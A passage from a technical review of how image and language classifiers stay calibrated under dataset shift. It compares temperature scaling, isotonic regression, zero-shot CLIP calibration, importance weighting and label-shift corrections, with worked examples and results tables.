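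A more flexible method can add further error when shifted inputs have confidences that the calibration set did not contain. In the example of the overconfident classifier, the clean predictions all have a raw confidence of 98% and are 90% accurate. Isotonic regression learns only this one mapping, and its step function is usually held constant beyond the data. It would therefore give the shifted inputs, whose raw confidence is 95%, a corrected confidence of 90%. Their accuracy is 70%, so the error is 20 points, compared with 14 for temperature scaling, which still lowers the confidence when the logits shrink. Real calibration sets cover a range of confidences, so the effect is usually smaller.

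Tomani and colleagues compared several corrections that they had fitted on clean data. They tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images that they had rotated, moved, sheared or zoomed, and seven networks on corrupted ImageNet images. Averaged over the networks in each group, ECE in percent was:

| Correction | CIFAR-10, 4 networks | ImageNet, 7 networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 11.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 15.9 | 7.5 |
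| Extended temperature scaling, 4 parameters | 15.2 | 6.3 |
| Isotonic regression that keeps the order of the classes | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary isotonic regression | 17.5 | 13.9 |

Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than temperature scaling for 10 of the 11 networks, and worse than no correction for 7. Flexibility alone does not explain this, because the version of isotonic regression that keeps the order of the classes is also much more flexible than a single temperature, and it did about as well as temperature scaling.

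A likelier cause is that ordinary isotonic regression usually fits a separate curve for each class, and a calibration set of 25,000 ImageNet images, for example, has only about 25 images per class. A step fitted to so few examples can give a class a probability at or near zero. If that class is the right one for a corrupted image, the negative log-likelihood rises sharply. For ResNet-50, the negative log-likelihood on shifted images was 2.81 without correction, 2.65 after temperature scaling and 7.97 after ordinary isotonic regression. The Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes less, rose only from 0.667 to 0.692.

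Splines show a similar pattern on newer networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, spline calibration and the order-preserving isotonic method beat temperature scaling on clean ImageNet for all six networks. Their lead shrank as corruption became more severe, and had reversed for one vision transformer at severity 5. We would expect this if the extra detail describes only clean data. Fitting that detail removes a few points of error on clean images, but the error that remains under severe corruption is much larger and has a different cause. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that isotonic regression and a variant that adapts the temperature to each input lost much of their benefit under severe corruption, especially noise.

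Methods that give each input its own temperature can also fail under shift. Several such methods for graphs set each item's temperature from its features or its position in the graph. Bahi argues that they all fail as ordinary temperature scaling does when the graph changes, because they fit their temperatures on labelled data from the original distribution. When the shift affects all items equally, Bahi's theory implies that they cannot, even in principle, beat a single well-chosen temperature.

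Flexible corrections can do better if the calibration data include the shift. In the mixed stream, the clean inputs have a raw confidence of 98% and the shifted ones 95%, so isotonic regression fitted on labelled examples of both could map 98% to 90% and 95% to 70%. When Tomani and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on images with every level of noise, it was well calibrated under strong shift and about as well calibrated on clean images as a version fitted only on clean images. This works only to the extent that confidence differs between clean and shifted inputs, so it would still fail on the sharp and grainy scans, which have the same confidence.

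## Overconfident and underconfident models under the same shift

The effect of dataset shift on calibration depends partly on whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident before the shift. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so an overconfident classifier's calibration error grows. An underconfident classifier's confidence is below its accuracy, so the same shift first brings the two closer together, and calibration can improve even though the classifier makes more mistakes.

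The effect is easy to work out when all groups of predictions err in the same direction. Suppose that average confidence on clean data is $u$ points below accuracy, and that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy by $\Delta$ points. ECE then changes from $u$ to

$$|\Delta - u|.$$

ECE falls to zero at $\Delta = u$, then rises, returning to its clean value at $\Delta = 2u$. A classifier that starts 8 points underconfident would have an ECE of 3% after a shift of 5 points, 4% after 12 and 12% after 20. One that was perfectly calibrated on clean data would have ECEs of 5%, 12% and 20% after the same shifts. After a shift of 16 points, the first classifier's ECE would be 8% again, but it would now be overconfident by 8 points, so a stable ECE can hide a change from underconfidence to overconfidence.

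A network can thus look robust either because shift changes its calibration only slightly (a small $\Delta$) or because it started underconfident.

### The 2021 comparison of 180 models

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on 79 ImageNet-style test sets: the clean images, the 75 corrupted copies, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The families included vision transformers, pretrained ResNets called BiT, and MLP-Mixer, which divides an image into patches as a vision transformer does but combines them with fully connected layers.

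On the corrupted images, ECE generally rose with severity, as it had in 2019, but it rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. The result after scaling is more informative because scaling on clean data brings every network's starting gap between confidence and accuracy close to zero. Since these two families kept their advantage, shift must have changed their calibration less.

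Within most families, larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on clean images, which agrees with the concern that Guo and colleagues raised in 2017. Under severe corruption, however, the larger networks were better calibrated in most families.

Minderer and colleagues also found that, under shift, ECE rose with classification error across models and test sets. For some families, a power law, $\text{ECE} = a \cdot \text{error}^k$, fitted the points well. They note that some of this correlation is expected because random noise in a network's outputs increases both errors. The networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and ECE on clean ImageNet also stayed unbeaten on the natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had found that the best calibration method on clean data was often not the best on shifted data. The 2021 results suggest that clean data are a better guide for choosing between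 architectures than for choosing between calibration methods. In the best families, calibration decayed so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem.

EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the one exception. This family was strongly underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell as corruption became more severe. Minderer and colleagues also computed the best temperature for each network at each severity. For most networks, it was slightly above 1 on clean images and rose with severity, but for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent it was below 1 on clean images. After temperature scaling on clean data, this family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for all the others.

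Minderer and colleagues suspected label smoothing, because EfficientNet was the only family in the study trained with it. They trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of smoothing. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing always gave a lower ECE than none, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean data, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They concluded that smoothing only lowers confidence, much as a higher temperature does, so it suits one level of shift and makes calibration worse at weaker ones.

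### Newer networks that start underconfident

In 2021 this looked like an oddity of one family. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found it in three of the stronger image networks of the following years. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), they compared six publicly available networks, all with final training on ImageNet:

| Network | Design | Pretraining | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | older |
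| Swin | transformer | none | older |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | older |
| BEiT | transformer | full ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of images | newer |
| EVA | transformer | full ImageNet, filling in hidden parts of images | newer |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional, with ideas from transformers | full ImageNet | newer |

On clean ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the older ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every group of predictions used to compute ECE, its average confidence was about 77%. The newer networks were also worse calibrated when ECE was computed with 25 or 50 groups instead of 15, and by other measures of calibration error.

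Across 19 types of corruption, ECE rose with severity for the older networks but fell for the newer ones, even though the newer networks also lost accuracy. Most of the newer networks became nearly calibrated or slightly overconfident, but ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under the strongest corruptions.

The effect of a network's starting point is clearest in the ImageNet-V2 results mentioned earlier, where ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. If no network crossed from underconfidence to overconfidence, these changes equal how far the shift moved each network toward overconfidence. The distances are similar in the two groups, so the newer networks improved mainly because they started out underconfident.

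Hekler and colleagues report that under stronger shifts, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer networks' calibration changed only a little. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration became much worse, and the newer networks' ECE stayed about the same or, for ConvNeXt, fell slightly. Part of this difference arises because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

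### What temperature scaling does to the advantage

A network that starts underconfident has some protection against shift, but temperature scaling on clean data removes that protection. On clean images, scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, below the 2.1% it achieved for ViT.

Under shift, the scaled network starts with a gap near zero, so its ECE is about $\Delta$. The unscaled network's is $|\Delta - u|$. If scaling raises confidence by about as much on shifted images as on clean ones, it helps as long as

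$$\Delta < \frac{u}{2}.$$

For ConvNeXt, the limit is a shift of about 4.7 points. The measured results agree with this, since scaling greatly reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift, but increased it on ImageNet-A.

Scaling began to hurt EVA's calibration much sooner. It already did so on ImageNet-V2, and on corrupted images it raised ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. The more flexible corrections also worsened calibration at these two severities. This would happen if EVA started out less underconfident than ConvNeXt, or if shift moved it further toward overconfidence. The hypothetical underconfident classifier in the discussion of clean temperatures failed in the same way.

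The harm is relative to each network's own uncorrected ECE. Even after correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift so, as with the vision transformers in 2021, their robustness does not come only from their initial calibration. Among the older networks, scaling reduced ECE for ResNet and ViT on both natural sets, though less on ImageNet-A, and barely changed it for Swin.

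Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling where calibration matters. The inequality suggests that scaling is the better choice if most inputs will resemble the clean data or differ mildly. If severe shift is likely and overconfidence is harmful, it may be better to leave some of the underconfidence uncorrected. Minderer and colleagues would object that an underconfident network is badly calibrated on ordinary inputs, and a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist would need extra reviews as a result.

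### Architecture or training

Hekler and colleagues also tested whether the newer networks keep this behaviour on other tasks. They took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models with ImageNet weights and trained them further on four medical data sets of between 780 and 109,309 images. They then applied 15 types of corruption to one of these data sets, which contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes.

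On skin lesions, calibration worsened under shift as usual, with ECE rising together with classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose the least, and ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under shift. Because the same architectures lost their ImageNet robustness on skin lesions, the researchers infer that it comes from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data.

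The inference seems right about architecture, but the experiment changed the kind of image, the number of classes, the amount of data and the training procedure all at once. Pretraining alone is not enough to produce the effect, because the medical networks also started from pretrained ImageNet weights. The older ViT is further evidence of this, since it was pretrained on the full ImageNet, as ConvNeXt was, and was still overconfident. Only one medical data set had a shift test, which used artificial corruptions.

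The two studies come to opposite views of architecture:

| | Minderer and colleagues | Hekler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 180 in 16 families | six, one version of each |
| ECE least affected by corruption | vision transformers, MLP-Mixer | ConvNeXt, BEiT, EVA |
| Convolutional networks | behind the best families | ConvNeXt among the most robust on ImageNet; best on all four medical sets |
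| Likely cause, in their view | architecture | training |
| Test behind this view | more pretraining data within one family | the same architectures on medical images |

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture explains the calibration gap between model families, since neither model size nor pretraining did. They thought the cause might be the assumption, built into convolutional networks, that nearby pixels belong together. To test the effect of pretraining data, they trained BiT networks on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, so a more than 200-fold increase in data made almost no difference. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. But they measured these values on clean ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence on whether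 more pretraining data slows the decay of calibration under shift.

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, dispute the architectural explanation. They compared ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using two versions of each, one trained on labelled images and the other a CLIP model, which learns from captioned photographs. The two networks trained on labelled images had the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5%. Both were slightly underconfident, and ConvNeXt was better calibrated. The researchers think the 2021 study favoured transformers because it included older types of convolutional networks. Both CLIP models were overconfident on clean ImageNet and on ImageNet-R. Each architecture was therefore underconfident or overconfident depending on how it was trained.

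Hekler and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the full ImageNet was overconfident. Vishniakov and colleagues tested a version trained with an improved recipe and found it slightly underconfident. Because the architecture and pretraining data were the same, the training recipe is the most likely cause of the difference. The 2021 label smoothing experiment comes closest to a controlled test of one ingredient, and it lowered confidence, as expected.

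Neither large study separates architecture from the rest of the training recipe. That would require training several architectures with identical data, augmentation, regularisation and schedules, and then varying these one at a time. Hekler and colleagues say they lacked the resources for such a study. It would also have to measure the starting gap separately from how much the gap changes under shift, because label smoothing may explain only the first.

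### Zero-shot models such as CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. The model consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the image's vector with each text's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. CLIP and similar models are known as vision-language models.

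The similarities are multiplied by a constant to give the logits, and the probabilities depend heavily on this constant. Suppose that among 1,000 classes one has a similarity of 0.30 and all the others 0.20. Without the constant, softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.11%. With a constant of 50 it is 13%, and with 100 it is 96%. This is probably why some studies find overconfidence and others underconfidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, give nearly uniform and therefore underconfident probabilities, while Vishniakov and colleagues found the released versions overconfident.

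The training data also matter. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but they tested OpenAI's models. Vishniakov and colleagues used OpenCLIP, a public reproduction trained on LAION, a different collection of captioned images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares both kinds of model and finds that they form separate clusters. Models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet networks.

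Temperature scaling often fails under shift for ImageNet networks but works much better for vision-language models. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, found zero-shot CLIP miscalibrated, but reported that a single temperature for each model worked across data sets and wordings of the class texts. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, tested this on 35 models. They fitted each temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other half, on ImageNet-R and on a set of black-and-white sketches. Before scaling, some ImageNet networks were better calibrated than the vision-language models. After scaling, the average ECE of the vision-language models fell to about 5%, while that of the ImageNet networks rose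 to about 15%. This rise would be expected if many of the ImageNet networks were underconfident on clean images, since the fitted temperatures would then have raised their confidence on the shifted ones.

About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to find a good temperature for a vision-language model, even with 1,000 classes. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, also lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and on the sketches. Tu and colleagues found that calibration error was only weakly related to the distance between the calibration and test images, and that the similarity of the class lists also mattered.

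A likely explanation is that a zero-shot model has not learned from ImageNet labels, so ImageNet is no more familiar to it than the sketches are. An ImageNet network has learned from those labels and become overconfident or underconfident on images of that kind. The zero-shot model's error is closer to a constant error of scale, which a single temperature can correct. The results fit this explanation, but none of the studies tests it directly. Researchers also disagree about whether the temperature carries over. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* states that a temperature fitted on labelled source data often fails under shift, but it makes this claim to motivate its own method, and the 35-model comparison is stronger evidence.

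Good average calibration also leaves room for large errors on particular shifts. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) uses prediction sets instead of single confidences. For each image, the method lists enough classes to include the right one 90% of the time on clean ImageNet. With the best of three ways of building the sets, the share of lists that contained the right class was:

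| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The three models are within about 3 points of each other on the first three datasets but 17 points apart on ImageNet-A. A different method of building the prediction sets reduced coverage on ImageNet-A to between 29% and 45%. A threshold set on clean data can therefore work for sketches and artworks but fail badly on photographs chosen to be hard.

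### Adapting a zero-shot model

Users often adapt CLIP to their own task to improve accuracy, but this can worsen calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also increased calibration error on every test set, clean and shifted. After temperature scaling, the zero-shot models were better calibrated than the fine-tuned ones.

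Lighter forms of adaptation have a similar effect. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) examined three: small added layers (adapters), learned replacements for the class texts (prompt learning), and adjustment on the unlabelled test images (test-time adaptation). All three left the model substantially worse calibrated under shift than zero-shot CLIP. The researchers attribute this to the logit range, the difference between an input's highest and lowest logit. Adaptation widens this range, which raises confidence. Their remedy, which needs no labels, rescales each input's logits to the range the zero-shot model gives for that input.

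*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to test-time adaptation. Its method restores the average spread of the probabilities to the zero-shot level, which gave the lowest average ECE on four natural ImageNet shifts for each adaptation method in the comparison. Both remedies use the zero-shot model as the standard, so they are limited by its calibration, which varies with the training data.

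Adaptation can also improve calibration. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE on the same four shifts of 3.92% for the zero-shot model, 3.00% for a prompt-tuned model and 2.03% for its own prompt-tuning method. These averages are for the classes used in tuning. On classes left out of tuning, ECE was 2.90% for the ordinary prompt-tuned model and 1.95% for the new method. The new method's ECE on ImageNet-V2 was 1.52%, but a perfectly calibrated classifier can show about that much by chance on the set's 10,000 images, so the ranking of the best methods there is uncertain.

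## Recalibrating with unlabelled data from the new distribution

A hospital that installs a new scanner collects thousands of scans within weeks but may wait months for the biopsy results that label them. The unlabelled scans show which inputs and confidences have become more common, but not how often the classifier is right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can work this out without some assumption about the labels. If two hospitals have identical scans, but the classifier is right 25% of the time at one and 75% at the other, a method without labels must return the same confidence at both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points at one of them.

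Every method that recalibrates with unlabelled data assumes that something stayed the same under the shift. Importance weighting assumes that the probability of each label given the input is unchanged (covariate shift). Corrections to the class odds assume that the distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged (label shift). A third group of methods assumes that confidence is still a usable guide to accuracy.

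### Weighting the labelled examples

Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the source data, which include the labelled calibration set, and $q(x)$ its frequency in the target data. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on an example, such as the negative log-likelihood that temperature scaling minimises. Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both, so the average loss on the target data is

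$$\sum_x q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The right side is an average over source data in which each example has the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A practitioner can therefore fit a temperature for the target data on source labels, by multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

In the earlier example of sharp and grainy scans, the share of sharp scans fell from 75% to 25%, so a sharp scan has a weight of 1/3 and a grainy one a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy is

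$$0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 3 \times 50\% = 60\%,$$

which is the true accuracy at the second hospital. The weighted fit returns the temperature that suits that hospital, 3.4 instead of 1.

In practice, nobody knows $p$ or $q$, and estimating the frequency of whole images is very hard. The usual solution is to train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the target data, then

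$$w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target inputs in its training data. With 100 scans from each hospital, 75 of the 100 sharp scans come from the first hospital and 25 from the second. The right $c$ for a sharp scan is 0.25, which gives a weight of 1/3. This step needs no diagnoses, only a record of where each scan came from.

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

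$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 750 of 1,000 labelled scans have a weight of 1/3 and the other 250 have a weight of 3, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,333. The effective sample size is therefore about 430, and the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 labelled scans from the second hospital.

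### Three versions of importance weighting

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, derived an upper bound on the target calibration error. The bound combines the weighted squared error on the source data with the domain classifier's error multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U = 3$ this factor is 256, so small errors in the domain classifier can matter a great deal. Park and colleagues therefore calibrate the domain classifier with its own temperature before using its weights to fit the main classifier's temperature.

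They also train an extra network layer to make the features of source and target inputs as similar as possible, which keeps the weights small. The original classifier still chooses the class, and a forecaster uses the aligned features to estimate the confidence.

The table gives their average ECE over ten runs, in percent. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The last row uses pictures of office objects, with DSLR photographs as the source and Amazon product pictures as the target.

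| Source and target | Accuracy | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST (no shift) | 99.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USPS to MNIST | 52.6 | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 77.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 65.9 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 29.6 | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
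| DSLR to Amazon | 30.0 | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone removed most of the calibration error for the shift from USPS to MNIST, but it was worse than ordinary temperature scaling for the shifts from MNIST to USPS and from MNIST to SVHN. For SVHN, the standard deviation of the ECE between runs was 9 points. Park and colleagues found that the weights in that case were close to zero for most source images, so a few images determined the temperature.

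In the DSLR row, temperature scaling nearly doubled the error. All of that error was overconfidence, so the average confidence must have been about 96% on images that the classifier got right 30% of the time. The likely cause is a very low temperature, fitted on only 74 images, almost all of which the classifier got right. Weighting cannot fix this, because it changes how much each image counts but not whether the classifier got it right.

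Pampari and Ermon showed that the weighting works for any post-hoc correction that minimises an average loss. They applied it to temperature scaling and to Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs and so can shift the logits as well as stretch them. To test how well the method works with the true weights, they built two-class problems from CIFAR-10. In one, the class ratio was 1 to 4 in the source data and 4 to 1 in the target data. Unweighted temperature scaling had an ECE of 12.4% on the target data. Using the true weights reduced it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% from fitting on target labels. This test is also a label shift, because it changes the class frequencies.

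Estimated weights did much less. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles such as clip art and product pictures, they tested all 12 pairs of source and target style. Averaged over the pairs, ECE in percent was:

| Correction | Source labels | Weighted source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.6 | 9.8 | 3.6 |

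Without any correction, ECE was 10.3%. Weighting lowered ECE for temperature scaling on six pairs and raised it on six others. For Platt scaling, weighting lowered ECE on 11 pairs, but part of that improvement only reversed harm caused by the unweighted fit. When Pampari and Ermon added enough random noise to the true weights, the weighted correction became worse than no correction.

TransCal (Wang et al., 2020) started from the finding that training a network to adapt to target data can raise its accuracy there but worsen its calibration. It uses the weights to estimate ECE on the target data, then minimises that estimate. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) reports that this estimate has lower bias and variance than the one in Park and colleagues' method, and that TransCal has no settings to tune.

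Moreo tested both methods on film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained three language models to separate positive from negative reviews in one collection, then drew 100 test sets of 250 reviews, moving in steps from that collection to another. Six pairs of collections and three models gave 18 comparisons. TransCal had the better average rank, but neither method beat ordinary Platt scaling on source labels overall. Both did beat it when the models were trained on Yelp and the new reviews were about films, which was probably the largest change of topic. Weighting may thus add more noise than it removes when the shift is mild.

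### Where importance weighting breaks down

The derivation divides by $p(x)$, so every kind of target input must also occur in the source data. Suppose 30% of the new hospital's scans come from a portable device whose images resemble nothing in the calibration set. No weighting of the labelled scans can represent these images, so the weighted loss reflects only the other 70% of scans, and the fitted temperature may be far off for the portable ones.

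If the overlap is small, some weights become very large. If only 1% of the first hospital's scans were grainy, each would need a weight of 75 to represent a hospital where 75% are, and 1,000 labelled scans would carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. The problem also grows with the number of features that shift. For independent, normally distributed features whose means each move by half a standard deviation, 1,000 examples carry as much information as about 80 with 10 features and about 7 with 20. Pampari and Ermon therefore estimate the weights from a network's features, which overlap more than raw images do. But features that don't distinguish the two hospitals may not distinguish sharp scans from grainy ones either, and then the weights are nearly equal and correct almost nothing.

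Weighting also fails if the labelling rule changes. Afrin and Shihab simulated this by keeping the distribution of scores fixed and reversing the relation between score and correctness. The Brier score was 0.314 both without weights and with the exact weights.

### Matching accuracy within each confidence level

Dong and colleagues avoid weights. Their condition for calibration to survive covariate shift, an unchanged average true probability at each confidence level, becomes a training penalty, the expectation consistency loss. An additional output layer, which learns from the source labels, estimates the true probability of each class for every input. The penalty sorts inputs into $B$ groups by confidence and compares the two data sets within each group:

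$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl\lVert \bar{P}_{s,j} - \bar{P}_{t,j} \bigr\rVert,$$

where $n_j$ of the $n$ target inputs fall in group $j$, and $\bar{P}_{s,j}$ and $\bar{P}_{t,j}$ are the average estimated probabilities of its source and target inputs. In the scan example, the estimates at 80% confidence would average 80% at the first hospital and 60% at the second. Training can remove this gap of 20 points by giving sharp scans 90% confidence and grainy ones 50%, which is right for any mix of the two.

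They tested the method on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, training on two of the sets and using the third as the target. The table gives ECE in percent for DenseNet-40, a 40-layer image network, averaged over ten runs. PseudoCal (2024) builds artificial target data by blending images.

| Target | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | Training with target labels |
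|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.4 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| USPS | 15.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SVHN | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

TransCal removed little of the error. The new loss and PseudoCal were within a point of each other on MNIST and USPS. On SVHN the new loss had much lower error than PseudoCal, but it was still 38%. This is probably because the extra output layer was trained only on source labels, so its probabilities for unfamiliar images can be wrong in the same way as the classifier's own. The method also needs the target data during training, so it can't recalibrate a model that has already been trained. Across the three networks tested, it changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +2.1 points.

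### Correcting the class odds under label shift

For two classes, dividing the earlier label-shift formula for one class by the same formula for the other leaves a rule for the odds. If a disease had prevalence $\pi$ in the source data and has $\pi'$ in the target data, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the odds of disease rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, which become 3.86, a probability of 79%. A prediction of 10% becomes 30%, and one of 90% becomes 97%.

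Multiplying the odds adds a constant to the logit, here 1.35, whereas temperature scaling divides it by $T$. Temperature scaling therefore can't make this correction, because it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged for every $T$. The rule also assumes that the old probabilities were calibrated for the source data.

The new prevalence is unknown, but it can be estimated from unlabelled data because the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same under label shift. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones in the calibration set, and flags 31% of the new scans. Then

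$$\pi' = \frac{31\% - 10\%}{80\% - 10\%} = 30\%.$$

With more than two classes, the same method solves a set of linear equations based on the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. The estimate is unstable if the classifier barely separates the classes. If the rates were 40% and 30% instead of 80% and 10%, an error of one point in the share of flagged scans would change the estimated prevalence by ten points.

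Expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002, uses the classifier's probabilities directly. It starts from the old class frequencies, corrects every prediction to match them, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. For example, a classifier might give 10% of the source scans a 50% probability of disease and the other 90% a probability of 5.6%, so that the average is the old prevalence of 10%. In the target data, 18.9% of the scans get the higher value. The estimated prevalence is 14% after the first round and 17.6% after the second, and it settles at 30%.

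The correction in this example depends on the assumption of label shift, under which the prevalence is 30% and the 50% predictions should be 79%. If the shift were instead a covariate shift, and the classifier's probabilities were the true ones, the new hospital would have more ambiguous scans, its prevalence would be 14%, and the 50% predictions would need no correction. Both explanations fit the unlabelled scans equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

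### LaSCal and expectation-maximisation compared

LaSCal (Popordanoska et al., 2024) handles label shift by choosing the temperature that minimises an estimate of the ECE on the target data. The estimate relies on the label shift assumption and approaches the true value as the data grow. Because LaSCal only adjusts a temperature, it can't change a prediction of 50%, but it can correct a classifier that was already poorly calibrated before the shift.

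Moreo compared it with other methods on ten two-class data sets of between 1,473 and 5,473 records. For each one, he drew 100 test samples of 250 records and set the share of positives in each sample at random between 0% and 100%. His measure is 100 times the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates over 15 groups, so a value of 1 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points. The medians over the ten data sets are:

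| Classifier | Platt scaling on source labels | LaSCal | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 8.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Expectation-maximisation had the lower error on nine of the ten data sets for logistic regression, whose probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated. LaSCal had the lower error on nine of ten for naive Bayes, a simple method known for extreme probabilities. This fits the theory, since expectation-maximisation assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. With 250 records per sample, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose predictions fall in all 15 groups would score about 1 by chance, so the best results are close to the smallest error this test can detect.

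### Matching confidence to an estimated accuracy

Given an estimate of accuracy on the unlabelled target data, a practitioner could choose the temperature at which average confidence equals that estimate. Several methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidences. Average thresholded confidence, from 2022, sets a threshold so that the share of source confidences above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target confidences above it as the estimate of target accuracy. For example, if source accuracy is 90% and 90% of source confidences exceed 62%, the threshold is 62%. If 74% of target confidences exceed 62%, the estimated target accuracy is 74%. Difference of confidences, from 2021, uses a regression to learn how accuracy changes with average confidence across many validation samples. Another approach trains two networks of the same design and uses the rate at which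 they disagree on the target data as an estimate of their error.

Take the overconfident classifier from the earlier table, whose shifted data had a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 70%. If the estimated accuracy is 74%, the matching temperature is

$$T = \frac{3}{\ln(0.74/0.26)} = 2.87.$$

Confidence is then 4 points too high, compared with 14 points when the temperature is fitted on clean data. Some methods instead use such an estimate to choose among artificially corrupted calibration sets.

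Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence fail when accuracy falls but confidence stays the same. They would miss the drop at the hospital with more grainy scans, where confidence is still 80%.

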